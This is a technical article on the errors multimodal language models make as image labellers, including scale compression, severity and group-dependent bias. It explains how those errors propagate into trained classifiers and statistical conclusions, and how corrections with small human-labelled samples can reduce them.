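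| With 30 exemplars | 0.56 | 94% | 41% | 52% |
| Without medical language | 0.82 | 87% | 37% | 5% |

Exemplars helped a lot at the top of the scale and little at the bottom. Removing the medical language made the scores worse, so medical caution is probably not the cause. The original prompt also referred to the survey's published scoring criteria, and without that context GPT-5 may have compared the drawings with a perfect clock instead of with what older people usually draw. GPT-5's scores showed the same inward pattern on 386 drawings from Thailand.

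### A scoring habit or poor vision

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the squeezing is a scoring habit rather than a failure to see the drawings properly. Their main evidence is that GPT-5 was able to use the top score, since it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that people had scored 4, but it gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings that people had scored 5.

A model that could not tell the two groups apart would do the same. Most of GPT-5's scores for these 200 drawings can be reconstructed from the published figures. It scored 81% of them at 4 or 5, which leaves about 38 at 3 or below. Humans had given 18 of those a 5, so they had given about 20 a 4.

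| GPT-5's score | Drawings people scored 4 | Drawings people scored 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 22 |
| 4 | about 54 | 60 |
| 3 or below | about 20 | 18 |

The two columns are nearly the same, so with the original prompt GPT-5's score gave almost no indication of whether people had rated a drawing 4 or 5. These numbers are consistent with GPT-5 giving 5s more often to the better drawings, but by at most about eight percentage points.

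The evidence for a consistent bias is much stronger at the bottom of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 0 to 34 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, and to only two of the 100 that they had scored 1. So it could tell many drawings in the two groups apart, but it gave a 0 only to the very worst. If apparent quality follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, a less strict threshold for a 0 would classify about 80% of each group correctly.

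The results with exemplars suggest that GPT-5 could also partly distinguish drawings that people scored 4 from those they scored 5. If the exemplars had only made its scores more generous, it would have given more 5s to the drawings people scored 4, and its errors on those would have grown. Instead, its total error over the 597 drawings fell by about 66 points. The additional correct 0s and 5s explain roughly 36 of those points if each had been one point off, so scores elsewhere improved too. Most likely, the exemplars helped because they showed how "reasonably accurate" differs from "accurate", which the rubric never specified.

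The vision transformer's better results show that the drawings contain enough information to separate the scores, but they don't show that GPT-5 detects it. The transformer had also learned where people set the boundaries between scores by training on many scored drawings. Even so, 25.6% of its scores erred toward the middle of the scale, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5, and the slopes relating each model's scores to the human ones differed by only 0.05.

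A direct test would show GPT-5 two clocks, one that humans scored 4 and one that they scored 5, and ask which is better. If GPT-5 usually picked the 5, the problem would be how it uses the scale. If it picked at random, no instruction about the scale would help.

### Why uncertainty moves scores inward

A sensible but uncertain rater would squeeze scores somewhat toward the middle of the scale. Suppose a rater thinks a drawing has a 45% chance of being a 5, a 35% chance of being a 4 and a 20% chance of being a 3. Answering 5 gives the best chance of being exactly right, but its expected error is 0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 2, or 0.75 points. Answering 4 has an expected error of 0.45 + 0.20, or 0.65. The gap is larger with squared errors, at 1.15 for answering 5 and 0.65 for answering 4. Because the scale has a top and a bottom, doubt can only lower the score of a very good drawing or raise that of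 a very bad one.

The same effect follows from a simple model of noisy perception. If the rater perceives the true score plus random noise, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is approximately

best estimate = m + r × (perceived score − m), where r = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

In a set with equally many drawings at each score from 0 to 5, the mean m is 2.5 and the true variance is 2.92. With a noise variance of 1, r is 2.92/3.92, or 0.74. Drawings that deserve a 5 then get 4.4 on average, and those that deserve a 0 get 0.6, although the rater has no specific bias against extreme scores.

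Errors in the human scores can also look like squeezing. If a human scorer mistakenly gives a drawing a 5, a labeller that correctly gives it a 4 appears to avoid the top score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined this problem using eleven models and school essays. On essays from Brazil's national exam, scored from 0 to 1,000, the models scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. On four other sets of essays, the study used a second human rater to separate real squeezing from errors in the first rater's scores. The squeezing remained clear on two sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the fourth.

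Grouping the images by the labeller's score instead of the human score is a useful check. If the images the labeller scores 4 have an average human score of 4, and the same holds for its other scores, the labeller is making the best use of uncertain evidence, even though a plot of its average score against the human score would still have a slope below 1.

### Training on human preferences

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the squeezing of ratings toward the middle of the scale comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards answers people prefer. People who rate things often avoid the ends of a scale, so a model trained on their preferences might learn to do the same. The study did not test this, which would require comparing the same model before and after that stage.

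Models do not squeeze their scores toward the middle on every task, which is evidence against the idea that preference training taught them to avoid extreme scores in general. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to rate the pleasantness of 900 photographs from 1 to 7 and compared the ratings with the averages of many people. The slope of the model's ratings against the human averages was above 1 for every model, from 1.04 to 1.39, so the models rated pleasant pictures as more pleasant than people did and unpleasant ones as less pleasant. Averaging the human ratings does not explain this, because when everyone rates every picture, the slopes of individual people against the group average have a mean of exactly 1.

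All 17 models were instruction-tuned, and such models usually also get preference training, so preference training does not always lead to squeezing. It could still contribute on some scales. The difference between the two tasks may matter more, because most people recognise a pleasant photograph, whereas the line between a 4 and a 5 for a clock is a convention of one test.

Results from studies of text and charts are also mixed. In *Do Language Model Agents Align with Humans in Rating Visualizations?* (2025), people's ratings in one task fell mainly between 45 and 90 on a 100-point scale, while the models' ratings fell between 70 and 85. Users therefore have to measure the slope for their own labeller and attribute.

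### Leniency and severity

GPT-4o was more lenient than two trained raters when it scored drawings by 190 fourth-graders in a South Carolina arts assessment. On a scale from 0 to 4, it averaged 2.59, while the raters averaged 2.19 and 2.35. Its scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.55 compared with 0.77 and 0.79, because it rarely gave a 0 or a 4. This narrower range alone cannot explain its higher average, since the raters' averages were above the midpoint of 2 and a pull toward the middle would have lowered them.

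Other labellers score too low. Most models in the creativity study described earlier gave more than half of the images a 1 or a 2 out of 5. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a similar pattern with text. Three language models gave lower average scores than human raters on six of seven sets of graded items. For essays by English learners, 36% of the human scores were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% of the scores from any of the three models.

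Models differ greatly in how severely they score. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, average scores on the Brazilian essays ranged from 30 points above the human scores for one model to 189 points below for another. On the other essays, the models' averages were spread over 15–33% of the scale, while two trained people who scored the same set differed by 1% or less. Switching models can therefore shift every score by more than switching trained human scorers would.

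Rounding the human ratings can also change how severe a labeller appears. Rao and Callison-Burch rounded the average human rating to a whole level, and nearly half of the averages for the learner essays fell exactly between two levels. One model they tested was 0.46 levels too severe when they rounded these averages up, 0.23 levels too severe when they did not round, and almost exactly right when they rounded down. Comparing a labeller with unrounded human averages avoids severity errors caused by rounding.

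### Errors that depend on the group

A labeller makes a group-dependent error when its gap from a trustworthy reference differs between groups. A difference between two groups' average scores is not necessarily an error, because streets in one district may really look wealthier than those in another. Finding a group-dependent error requires reference scores for each group, because checking only the overall average can miss it.

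Exemplars can introduce such errors. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge whether skin lesions were malignant, using lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The prompts contained exemplars from patients with light and dark skin, and the researchers varied how many of the malignant exemplars came from each group while keeping the number of exemplars fixed. The models labelled test lesions malignant more often in the group that supplied more of the malignant exemplars. The rates for the two groups differed by up to 30 percentage points, although 25% of the test lesions in each group were malignant.

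The effect was smaller, about 10 points, when the researchers did the same with chest X-rays of men and women. The models could recognise skin tone in a photograph much more easily than sex in an X-ray, which probably explains the difference. If so, models that are better at recognising groups may also be more easily misled by unbalanced exemplars.

Balancing the exemplars did not always solve the problem. Without exemplars, GPT-4o treated the two skin groups almost equally. With exemplars that had the same malignancy rate in both groups, it labelled about 10 percentage points more lesions malignant on dark skin than on light skin. Gemini had a gap of about 20 points without exemplars, which narrowed slightly with them. The test set had only 52 lesions per group, so 10 points is about five lesions and the size of the effect is uncertain.

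Some labels, such as "dishonest" or "kind", should not differ between groups at all. Malik and colleagues had five small models judge such traits from faces. The models gave men an above-average probability of a "yes" on 62–100% of the negative traits. For women, four models did so on none of the negative traits and the other on 6%. Faces with darker skin also tended to get more negative traits, and four models gave negative traits more often to people in their fifties than to people in their twenties.

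These percentages show the direction of the differences but not their size, because a trait counted if the group's average probability was above the overall average by any amount for at least one of five wordings. The study also reports a bias score, the number of traits out of 100 with a significant difference between groups, averaged over gender, race, age and skin tone. All five models scored 98 or more. An unbiased model would score about 23, not 0 as the study suggests, because five independent tests at the 5% level would flag about that many traits by chance. Chance doesn't explain scores near 100, but the researchers did not control for facial expression, which could account for part of the differences.

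Malik and colleagues repeated the skin-tone test for four traits at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5 and found significant differences every time.

Xiao and colleagues added up to five examples to their body-image prompts. This improved the models' agreement with people, most for GPT-5, but not consistently, and the models still made different errors on men and women. A researcher who used these ratings to compare reactions to male and female bodies could mistake the models' errors for a difference between the pictures.

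Models can also err in one direction when asked to imitate a group of raters. Ridoy and colleagues also asked their 17 models to rate the photographs as a young adult and as an older one. Sixteen gave lower average ratings when imitating the older adult. On 54 pleasant pictures marked as sensitive in the collection, the older persona lowered the ratings by 0.85 points on average, whereas people aged 60 and over rated them 0.44 points higher than young people did. Only 25 people aged 60 or over had rated pleasantness, so the difference between older and young people could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.86 points, but even 0.10 would mean that older people gave higher ratings.

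The models shared this error. After allowing for how pleasant each picture was, their picture-by-picture age differences correlated with one another at 0.43 on average, but with the human differences at only 0.03.

Errors can also depend on the kind of object in the image. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), five models counted parts of familiar things that the researchers had altered, such as an Adidas-like logo with four stripes or a dog with five legs. The models were right every time on unaltered pictures but 17% of the time on altered ones, where about three-quarters of their answers were the usual number, such as four legs for a dog. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, so the surroundings had encouraged the familiar answer. Newer models may do better. A company that uses a labeller to find counterfeit logos should test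 it on counterfeits, because tests on genuine logos would not reveal these errors.

### Remapping scores

Remapping converts a labeller's scores to the human scale with a rule fitted on images that people have also scored. The simplest rule adds a constant, which corrects leniency or severity. A linear rule also adjusts the slope. A lookup table replaces each score with the average human score of the images to which the labeller gave that score.

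Remapping works well when the labeller ranks images correctly but uses the scale differently from people. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, the models did worst on the criteria they scored most harshly, and this link disappeared after the researchers shifted the scores for each criterion. A shift also needs few human scores. If the gaps between labeller and people have a standard deviation of 1 point, 100 images are enough to estimate the shift with a standard error of 0.1. Dividing the same images among the rows of a six-row lookup table would leave about 17 per row, with a standard error of about 0.24 in each.

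Remapping gives images with the same score the same new score, so it can't restore a distinction that the labeller doesn't make. Among the clock drawings that people scored 4 or 5, those that GPT-5 scored 4 had an average human score of 4.53, and those that it scored 5 had an average of 4.46. A lookup table would turn both scores into about 4.5. The average would then be right, but good and excellent clocks would get the same score. The Llama model in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of text, is an extreme case. It scored nearly every item 8, and remapping would give all of those items the same score.

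The bottom of the clock scale is only a little more promising. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 drawings that deserved a 0, and a lookup table cannot separate these from the drawings that deserved a 1. However, GPT-5 may detect a difference that its whole-number scores do not show, and a finer output could preserve it. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes this point about scores in general. Suppose a labeller gives one drawing probabilities of 5% for a 3, 55% for a 4 and 40% for a 5, and gives another drawing 40%, 55% and 5%. Both get a 4, but their probability-weighted scores are 4.35 and 3.65, so a remapping rule can treat them differently. GPT-5 does not return probabilities, so its users would need repeated runs or a finer scale.

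A remapping rule also depends on the mixture of images used to fit it. In the balanced clock set, drawings that GPT-5 scores 4 have an average human score of about 4.5. If a clinic received three times as many drawings that deserve a 5 as deserve a 4, that average would be about 4.8. The human-scored sample should therefore resemble the images the labeller will score, or the researcher should weight it to match.

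Stretching squeezed scores back to the human range increases their typical error. For the uncertain rater described above, with a noise variance of 1, the squeezed estimates have a typical error of 0.86 points. Dividing by the slope of 0.74 removes the squeeze but raises the error to 1 point, because it magnifies the noise along with the real differences. The squeezed scores are therefore the best guesses for individual images. Stretched scores are better for comparing the averages of two districts, since squeezing makes the difference between them look smaller than it is.

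A single correction rule can't fix errors that differ between groups of images. If a labeller scores winter photographs one point too low and summer ones correctly, and the sample has equal numbers of both, the fitted rule adds half a point to every score. The winter scores are then half a point too low and the summer scores half a point too high. Fitting a separate rule for each season solves this, provided that people have scored enough photographs from each season and their scores don't share the labeller's bias.

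## What happens when the labels train another model or feed an analysis

People usually collect image labels to use them for something else. A company may train a small classifier on a million labels so that it can stop paying for the labeller, and a researcher may use labels to compare two cities. The labeller's errors carry over into both the classifier and the comparison, but an error that hardly affects one can ruin the other.

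### Two groups with the same true share

Suppose a researcher has 500 photographs from each of two districts and wants to know what share show graffiti. The true share is 40% in both. In both districts, the labeller wrongly reports graffiti in 5% of the photographs without it. It detects graffiti in 90% of the photographs that show it in district A but only 75% in district B, perhaps because B has darker walls.

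| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with graffiti | 200 | 200 |
| Graffiti found | 180 | 150 |
| Graffiti missed | 20 | 50 |
| Clean photographs wrongly labelled | 15 | 15 |
| Total labelled "graffiti" | 195 (39%) | 165 (33%) |

The labeller is 90% accurate, with 100 errors in 1,000 photographs, but its labels show a gap of six percentage points between the districts that does not exist. A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05, so the researcher could publish the gap as a finding. District A's figure is nearly right only because its 20 misses and 15 false alarms almost cancel. Collecting more photographs makes the false gap look more significant. With 5,000 per district, the gap is still six points, but the p-value falls below one in a billion.

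### What a downstream model learns

Training adjusts a downstream model to match the labels as closely as possible on average. Given enough images and enough flexibility, the model learns to predict the labeller's average answer for each kind of image. This is the mean score if the labels are scores, or the share of those images that received each label if they are categories.

The effect on district B therefore depends on which 50 photographs the labeller missed. If it missed them at random, every photograph with graffiti had a 75% chance of the right label. The downstream model learns to give such photographs a 75% probability of graffiti, which is above half, so it labels them "graffiti". It would find nearly all the graffiti and so be more accurate than the labels that trained it. If the 50 missed photographs all show pale tags on light walls, the labeller usually labels such photographs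 "no graffiti", and the downstream model learns to do the same. Training it on more photographs labelled in the same way would not correct this.

Even random errors mean that more training images are needed. If the labeller flips 15% of the labels at random, the difference between the average labels of graffiti and clean photographs shrinks by 30%, and detecting it equally reliably takes about twice as many images. A large model trained on few images can also memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging over them.

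Noise in category labels is nearly harmless when there are plenty of images and the labeller's most common answer is correct for every kind of image. For scores, the errors must instead average zero for every kind of image. Even when the downstream model chooses the right categories, its probabilities can be wrong, as with the 75% probability of graffiti it gives for photographs that certainly show it.

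Image labels often break these conditions because many of the labeller's errors depend on something visible in the image. A downstream model can recognise fog, bare trees or an excellent clock drawing as easily as the labeller can, so it can learn to repeat the labeller's errors, such as marking down a foggy street or withholding the top score from an excellent clock drawing. Deterministic decoding makes this worse because it gives a near-tie the same label every time.

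Xu and colleagues note that on a graded scale, a score one level off usually does little harm to later analysis or training, while an error of two or more levels can distort both. But one-level errors add up if they are all in the same direction, as they were when models gave a 4 to clocks that should have scored 5.

Labelling errors matter more when the labels train a reward model, whose scores are then used to train an image generator. The generator learns to produce images that score highly, including images whose high scores are wrong, so a rare error can become common in its output.

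### Experiments with images

Few experiments have trained an image model on a multimodal model's labels and then checked the result against human labels. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. It covers object categories and factual questions, which have right answers, but not rubric scores such as the wealth of a street.

GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning and then labelled images from standard collections. The same small network was then trained once on GPT-4o's labels and once on the collection's own labels, which were treated as human labels. The last column shows a mixed approach, in which the collection's labels replaced the ones GPT-4o estimated were most likely to be wrong. The number replaced equalled the number GPT-4o had got wrong.

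| Collection | Wrong GPT-4o labels | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, GPT-4o labels | Accuracy, suspicious labels replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals) | 11.5% | 88.7% | 81.6% | 88.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 21.8% | 93.0% | 82.9% | 89.2% |
| Stanford Cars | 9.6% | 87.9% | 83.7% | 86.0% |
| VQA-RAD (questions about medical scans) | 30.2% | 67.8% | 61.0% | 67.0% |

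Classifiers trained on GPT-4o's labels were between 4 and 10 points less accurate than those trained on human labels. On the three collections of ordinary pictures, the drop was roughly half the share of wrong labels, which suggests that only some of the labelling errors carried over to the classifier. On the clothing pictures, the classifier was right 82.9% of the time, although only 78.2% of its training labels were right. It was still ten points behind the classifier trained on human labels, so GPT-4o had probably confused particular kinds of garment consistently enough for the classifier to learn the mistakes.

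Replacing the suspicious labels with human ones recovered most of the loss and would have required people to label only 10–30% of the images. The largest remaining gap was on clothing, at almost four points. These results come from one 2024 labeller, and a more accurate one would leave fewer errors for the trained model to learn.

These figures may not apply to graded attributes, such as the wealth of a street. A similar test for wealth would need human ratings of thousands of images for training and hundreds more for testing, and people usually use a model as a labeller to avoid the cost of those ratings.

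### Test sets from the same labeller

Developers often label a large set of images with a language model, train a downstream model on most of them and test it on the rest. The test measures how well the downstream model copies the labeller. Suppose the labeller's errors in the two districts all follow visible patterns, and a downstream model reproduces every one of them. It scores 100% on a test set with the labeller's own labels, although it is right about only 90% of the photographs. A perfect model scores 90% on the same test, because its answers differ from the labeller's wherever the labeller is wrong. A developer who used this test to choose between the two would pick the worse model.

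*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) reports figures from both kinds of test. LAION-400M is a public collection of 400 million captioned images from the web, and developers have used it to train several well-known image models. The researchers wanted to know how it portrays different groups of people. They had three small multimodal models label the perceived gender of people in 3 million cropped pictures, kept 100,000 on which the models agreed, and trained a classifier on 80% of those.

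The classifier was 97.2% accurate on the tenth of the 100,000 pictures that the researchers had held back, and 95% and 90% accurate on two outside collections. Part of the drop may have come from the outside collections themselves, which had only two categories instead of four, and the researchers suspect labelling errors in the one where the classifier scored 90%. The held-back pictures were also easier than those on the web at large, because the researchers had dropped most pictures on which the three models disagreed.

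For perceived race and ethnicity, the classifier was 87.4% accurate on its own test set. That accuracy doesn't measure how the classifier compares with human labellers, so two people also labelled 648 pictures. The classifier agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.638 against 0.654 between the two people.

The human check also showed that when a person was mostly out of view, the classifier sometimes assigned a gender from the clothing, while the human annotators chose "unclear". The original test set could have hidden this error, because if the three multimodal models that labelled it also judged by clothing, those answers would have counted as correct.

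### How skewed data affects a model

Girrbach and colleagues also measured how well the make-up of the training data predicts a model's gender bias. For words such as "sailor", they took the LAION-400M images that have the word in their captions and show only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They compared this share with the bias of two models. For CLIP, which scores how well an image fits a text, they measured whether the word fitted pictures of women or of men more closely. For Stable Diffusion, an image generator, they generated 100 pictures per word and calculated the share showing women.

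A straight line fitted to the data explained 57–71% of the word-to-word variation in CLIP's bias, depending on the pictures used to test it, and about 64% of the variation in Stable Diffusion's bias. A word that appears in the data mostly with pictures of men therefore tends to produce pictures of men.

CLIP and Stable Diffusion learned from web captions, and the gender labels served only to measure the collection afterwards, so this result does not test labelling error. It is also only a correlation, because nobody retrained a model on altered data. Still, it makes it likely that a labeller whose errors created a similar skew, for instance by captioning surgeons as men, would pass that skew on to a model trained on its captions.

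The fit for Stable Diffusion may be slightly overstated, because one of the three multimodal models that supplied the classifier's training labels also labelled the gender of people in the generated pictures. If that model tends to label people in nurses' uniforms as women, the same error appears on both sides of the comparison and raises the correlation.

### What label errors do to research conclusions

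A classifier trained on the labels could average away random errors, but the same errors distort an analysis. If a labeller flips 15% of yes-or-no labels at random, two districts with true shares of 40% and 60% appear to have 43% and 57%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. With numerical scores, errors that average zero make the difference between two group averages less precise but don't bias it.

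In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared random and systematic errors in a simulation of 10,000 patients, half of whom had taken a new drug. Three simulated labellers read the patients' records for signs of a side effect. The drug's true effect was a coefficient of 1.0 in a logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes.

| Simulated labeller | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
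|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients, 1% in others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients, 30% in others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The labels from the least accurate labeller gave the estimate of the drug's risk closest to the truth. Of the two accurate labellers, one made the drug look safer than it is and the other made it look more dangerous. A researcher who chose between them by accuracy would have had no warning of this.

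The same study repeated two published analyses of text with different models as labellers. The first was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 American schoolchildren, in which human graders' scores had given an effect on writing of 0.44. Eight language models graded the same essays, and their scores all gave a positive effect, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones, at 0.73, produced only a modest effect, while the one with the largest effect had a correlation of 0.65. The second analysis was about whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news. Labels from some models reproduced the original finding, while labels from others suggested the opposite, that officials get blamed for bad news.

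The largest study of this problem is Baumann, Röttger and colleagues' *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which also uses only text. The title refers to reaching wrong conclusions, by accident or on purpose, because of the choice of model or prompt. The researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published data sets and wrote 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether one party's manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than another's. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and with labels from 18 language models, using several prompts per task.

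Labels from the best models led to a different conclusion from the human labels in about 31% of cases, compared with about 50% for the smallest models and 53% for random labels. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, missed 32% of the differences that the human labels did show, and reversed the direction of another 4%.

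Accurate labels did not guarantee correct conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored 93% on F1, a measure of accuracy, and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Wrong conclusions were no less common on tasks where people agreed almost perfectly. They also occurred with models that passed Calderon and colleagues' test of whether a model can replace a human rater.

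Researchers can also exploit this sensitivity. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. For 68% of the hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference in the wrong direction. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers fix the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried.

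Part of the 31% comes from the test itself. Many hypotheses lie close to the significance threshold, where a few changed labels can change the result, and the result from human labels is also only an estimate from a sample. Errors were most frequent near the threshold but remained common for clear effects. GPT-4o was the strongest of the models, and current ones would probably do better, but it is hard to say by how much because accuracy explained only a small part of the differences in risk.

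A study using images found a similar result. In *Paying for Too Many Tokens?*, Zhu and Gligorić (2026) had GPT-4o-mini label the mood of characters in 900 short clips from *Friends*, then tested whether main characters express more negative feelings than supporting ones. Human labels showed that they do, with a coefficient of +0.27. The most accurate set-up used only the transcript, and its labels gave −0.43, a significant effect in the wrong direction. A set-up that included 16 frames from each clip gave −0.39.

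This labeller is weak, with only 59–61% of its labels correct, but more accurate labels can fail as well. In a test on TikTok videos, the same model picked the creator's own topic tag from a list of 18 about 83% of the time, yet it estimated that 10.7% of the videos were in the "funny videos" category, when the true share was 5.0%.

### Correcting an estimate with a small human sample

The false gap between the two districts disappears if people label a random sample from each. Prediction-powered inference combines such a sample with the labeller's output:

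corrected share = labeller's share over all images + average of (human label − labeller's label) over the sample

"Graffiti" counts as 1 and "no graffiti" as 0. Suppose people label 100 random photographs from district B. On average, the labeller will have missed graffiti in ten of them and wrongly reported it in three. The correction is (10 − 3)/100 = 0.07, which raises the estimated share of photographs with graffiti from 0.33 to 0.40.

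The difference between the human and the machine label is +1 for 10% of the photographs, −1 for 3% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.13 − 0.07², or 0.125. The standard error of the correction is √(0.125/100), or about 0.035. An estimate from the 100 human labels alone has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or about 0.049. Reaching 0.035 without the labeller would take about 190 human labels, so the machine labels are worth some 90 human ones. (If the researcher cares only about these 500 photographs, both standard errors are about a tenth smaller, because people have already labelled a fifth of them.)

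Each district needs its own correction, as the winter and summer photographs did in the earlier example. The labeller's shares are one point too low in A and seven points too low in B, so using one correction for both would add about four points to each and leave the false gap unchanged.

The corrected gap is also imprecise. With 100 human labels per district, its standard error is about 4.4 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a true gap of up to nine points in either direction. In a large collection, a researcher would need about 425 human labels per district to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of six points, or about 1,050 without the labeller.

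A poor labeller can make the estimate worse. The method helps only if the differences between human and machine labels vary less than the human labels themselves. For an attribute that appears in 5% of images, the human labels have a variance of 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. If the labeller is wrong about 6% of the images, with as many false alarms as misses, the differences have a variance of 0.06, and the estimate would be more precise without the machine labels. Some versions of the method avoid this by using the human sample to estimate how much weight to give the machine labels.

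Design-based supervised learning is a close relative. It uses the human sample to train a small model that predicts the human label from the machine label and other information, such as the district, and then corrects that prediction. Both methods can use samples in which some images had a higher chance of selection than others. For each image, the researcher calculates

corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

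and drops the second term for images that nobody checked. An image with a 20% chance of selection counts five times when it is selected, because it stands for four similar images that people did not label. On average, the corrected values equal the human labels however bad the predictions are.

This guarantee holds only if the researcher chose the images at random, with known probabilities all above zero, rather than using photographs that happened to be easy to label. The human labels must also be right. When researchers re-labelled 625 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard image collection, the measured accuracy of multimodal models rose by up to 10.8%, according to *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026). Human mistakes shift the corrected estimate unless there are as many false alarms as misses, in which case they only make it less precise.

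The human sample must also be kept strictly separate from the search for a good prompt, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) advises. Otherwise the correction would come out too small.

In *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis*, Maranca, Chung and colleagues (2025) applied design-based supervised learning to images. They studied how violent protest pictures look, pictures from the Black Lives Matter movement on Twitter, and American news coverage of migrant caravans, and found that even a highly accurate labeller's few errors can bias the results. Zhu and Gligorić, who review that work, report that at 90% accuracy the usual confidence intervals missed the true value too often, while the corrected ones contained it as often as they should with a few hundred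 human labels.

In Zhu and Gligorić's test on their own videos, prediction-powered inference moved the coefficient for negative feelings from the wrong sign to +0.19, close to the true +0.27. But the sample was small and the confidence interval ran from −1.0 to 1.5, so the researcher would have learned almost nothing about the characters.

Baumann and colleagues found a similar trade-off. With as few as 100 human labels, correcting the estimates brought false positives down to about the intended 5%, whereas simply mixing human and machine labels left them at 30% or more. But the correction also made the estimates miss up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences. Using 1,000 human labels alone led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, a lower average than any method that used the models. Adding labels from a strong model helped when people could label only a few texts.

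### Probabilities in place of single labels

The correction becomes more precise if the researcher keeps the labeller's probabilities. Suppose the labeller marks every photograph in a set as "graffiti", with a probability of 60% for half of them and 98% for the other half, and these probabilities are accurate. If the researcher uses only the labels, the difference between the model's label and the human label has a variance of 0.166. Using the probabilities as predictions instead lowers the variance to 0.130, which reduces the standard error by about 12% for the same number of human labels.

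Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested this on text. Three language models labelled opinions in news sentences, hate speech in online comments and types of protest in event reports. Each model wrote out a probability for every category, so the method works even when the provider does not return token probabilities. Wang and Li used the labels to estimate differences between groups and compared these estimates with those from human labels for all the texts.

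Without human correction, probabilities gave smaller errors than single labels in only five of the nine combinations of model and data set. After correction with a few hundred human labels, they did so in all nine. Using probabilities instead of single labels reduced errors by 3–21% with the direct correction and by 1–4% with the version that trains a small model first. This gain can decide whether the labeller is worth using. On the event reports, directly correcting GPT-5.6 Luna's single labels gave a typical error of 5.21 percentage points, slightly worse than the 5.19 from human labels alone. With probabilities, the error was 4.40.

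Correction did not always reduce the error in this study. On the event reports, the uncorrected labels gave smaller errors (3.4 to 4.1 points) than any corrected estimate, because the models' biases happened to be small and the correction added noise from the human sample. On the news sentences, the direct correction cut the error of Qwen3-32B's probabilities from 16.8 points to 9.8. A researcher needs human labels to know which of these situations applies.

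### Corrections without human labels

If the researcher knew the labeller's error rates, they would need no more human labels. In district B, the labeller reports graffiti in 5% of clean photographs and 75% of those with graffiti, so the observed 33% implies a true share of (0.33 − 0.05)/(0.75 − 0.05), or 40%.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, estimate such error rates from the pattern of agreement among three or more labellers. In the simplest case, three labellers give yes-or-no answers, which can combine in eight ways. The shares of the eight combinations add up to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are the true share and each labeller's miss rate and false-alarm rate. Two labellers would provide only three numbers for five unknowns.

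The calculation works only if the labellers' errors are independent of one another once the true label is known. Egami and Shin relax this condition by allowing errors to be related through features of the item that the researcher has measured, such as the difficulty of a text or the quality of an image. They advise using models from different families with randomly chosen prompts. With more than three labellers, the data can partly test the assumption.

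This assumption is hard to satisfy with multimodal models. Models from three companies all rated foggy streets as worse-looking in Tan's experiment, so a researcher would have to include fog among the measured features. Some shared errors cannot be corrected. If all three labellers miss every pale tag in district B, they agree perfectly on those 50 photographs, and the method would put B's share at about 30%. Recording which walls are pale would not help, because all three labellers give the same answer for them.

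### Correcting an estimate or training a model

Correcting an estimate doesn't correct the individual labels. In district B, people check 100 of 500 photographs, so each has a 20% chance of selection. If a checked photograph shows graffiti that the labeller missed, its corrected value is 0 + (1 − 0)/0.2, or 5. A checked false alarm gets 1 + (0 − 1)/0.2, or −4. The corrected values average to the right share over the district, but a 5 on a scale from 0 to 1 is useless as a label for one photograph. Any errors in the unchecked photographs' labels remain.

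Lin and colleagues adapted the formula to training by applying it to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

corrected loss = loss on the machine label + (loss on the human label − loss on the machine label) / chance of selection

The result depends heavily on how the researcher chooses the images to check. In one version, an image's chance of selection was proportional to the estimated chance that its label was wrong. An image with a 1% chance of selection counts a hundred times if selected, and a few such images can dominate the training. The car classifier reached only 11.5% accuracy this way, compared with 83.7% when it trained on the uncorrected labels.

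Checking only the most suspicious labels, with no extra weight, gave 86.0%. This method loses the guarantee because images below the threshold are never checked, so errors that don't look suspicious stay in the data. A classifier trained on these labels can still work well if enough of the other labels are right, but the method is unsuitable for estimating a share because the remaining bias is unknown.

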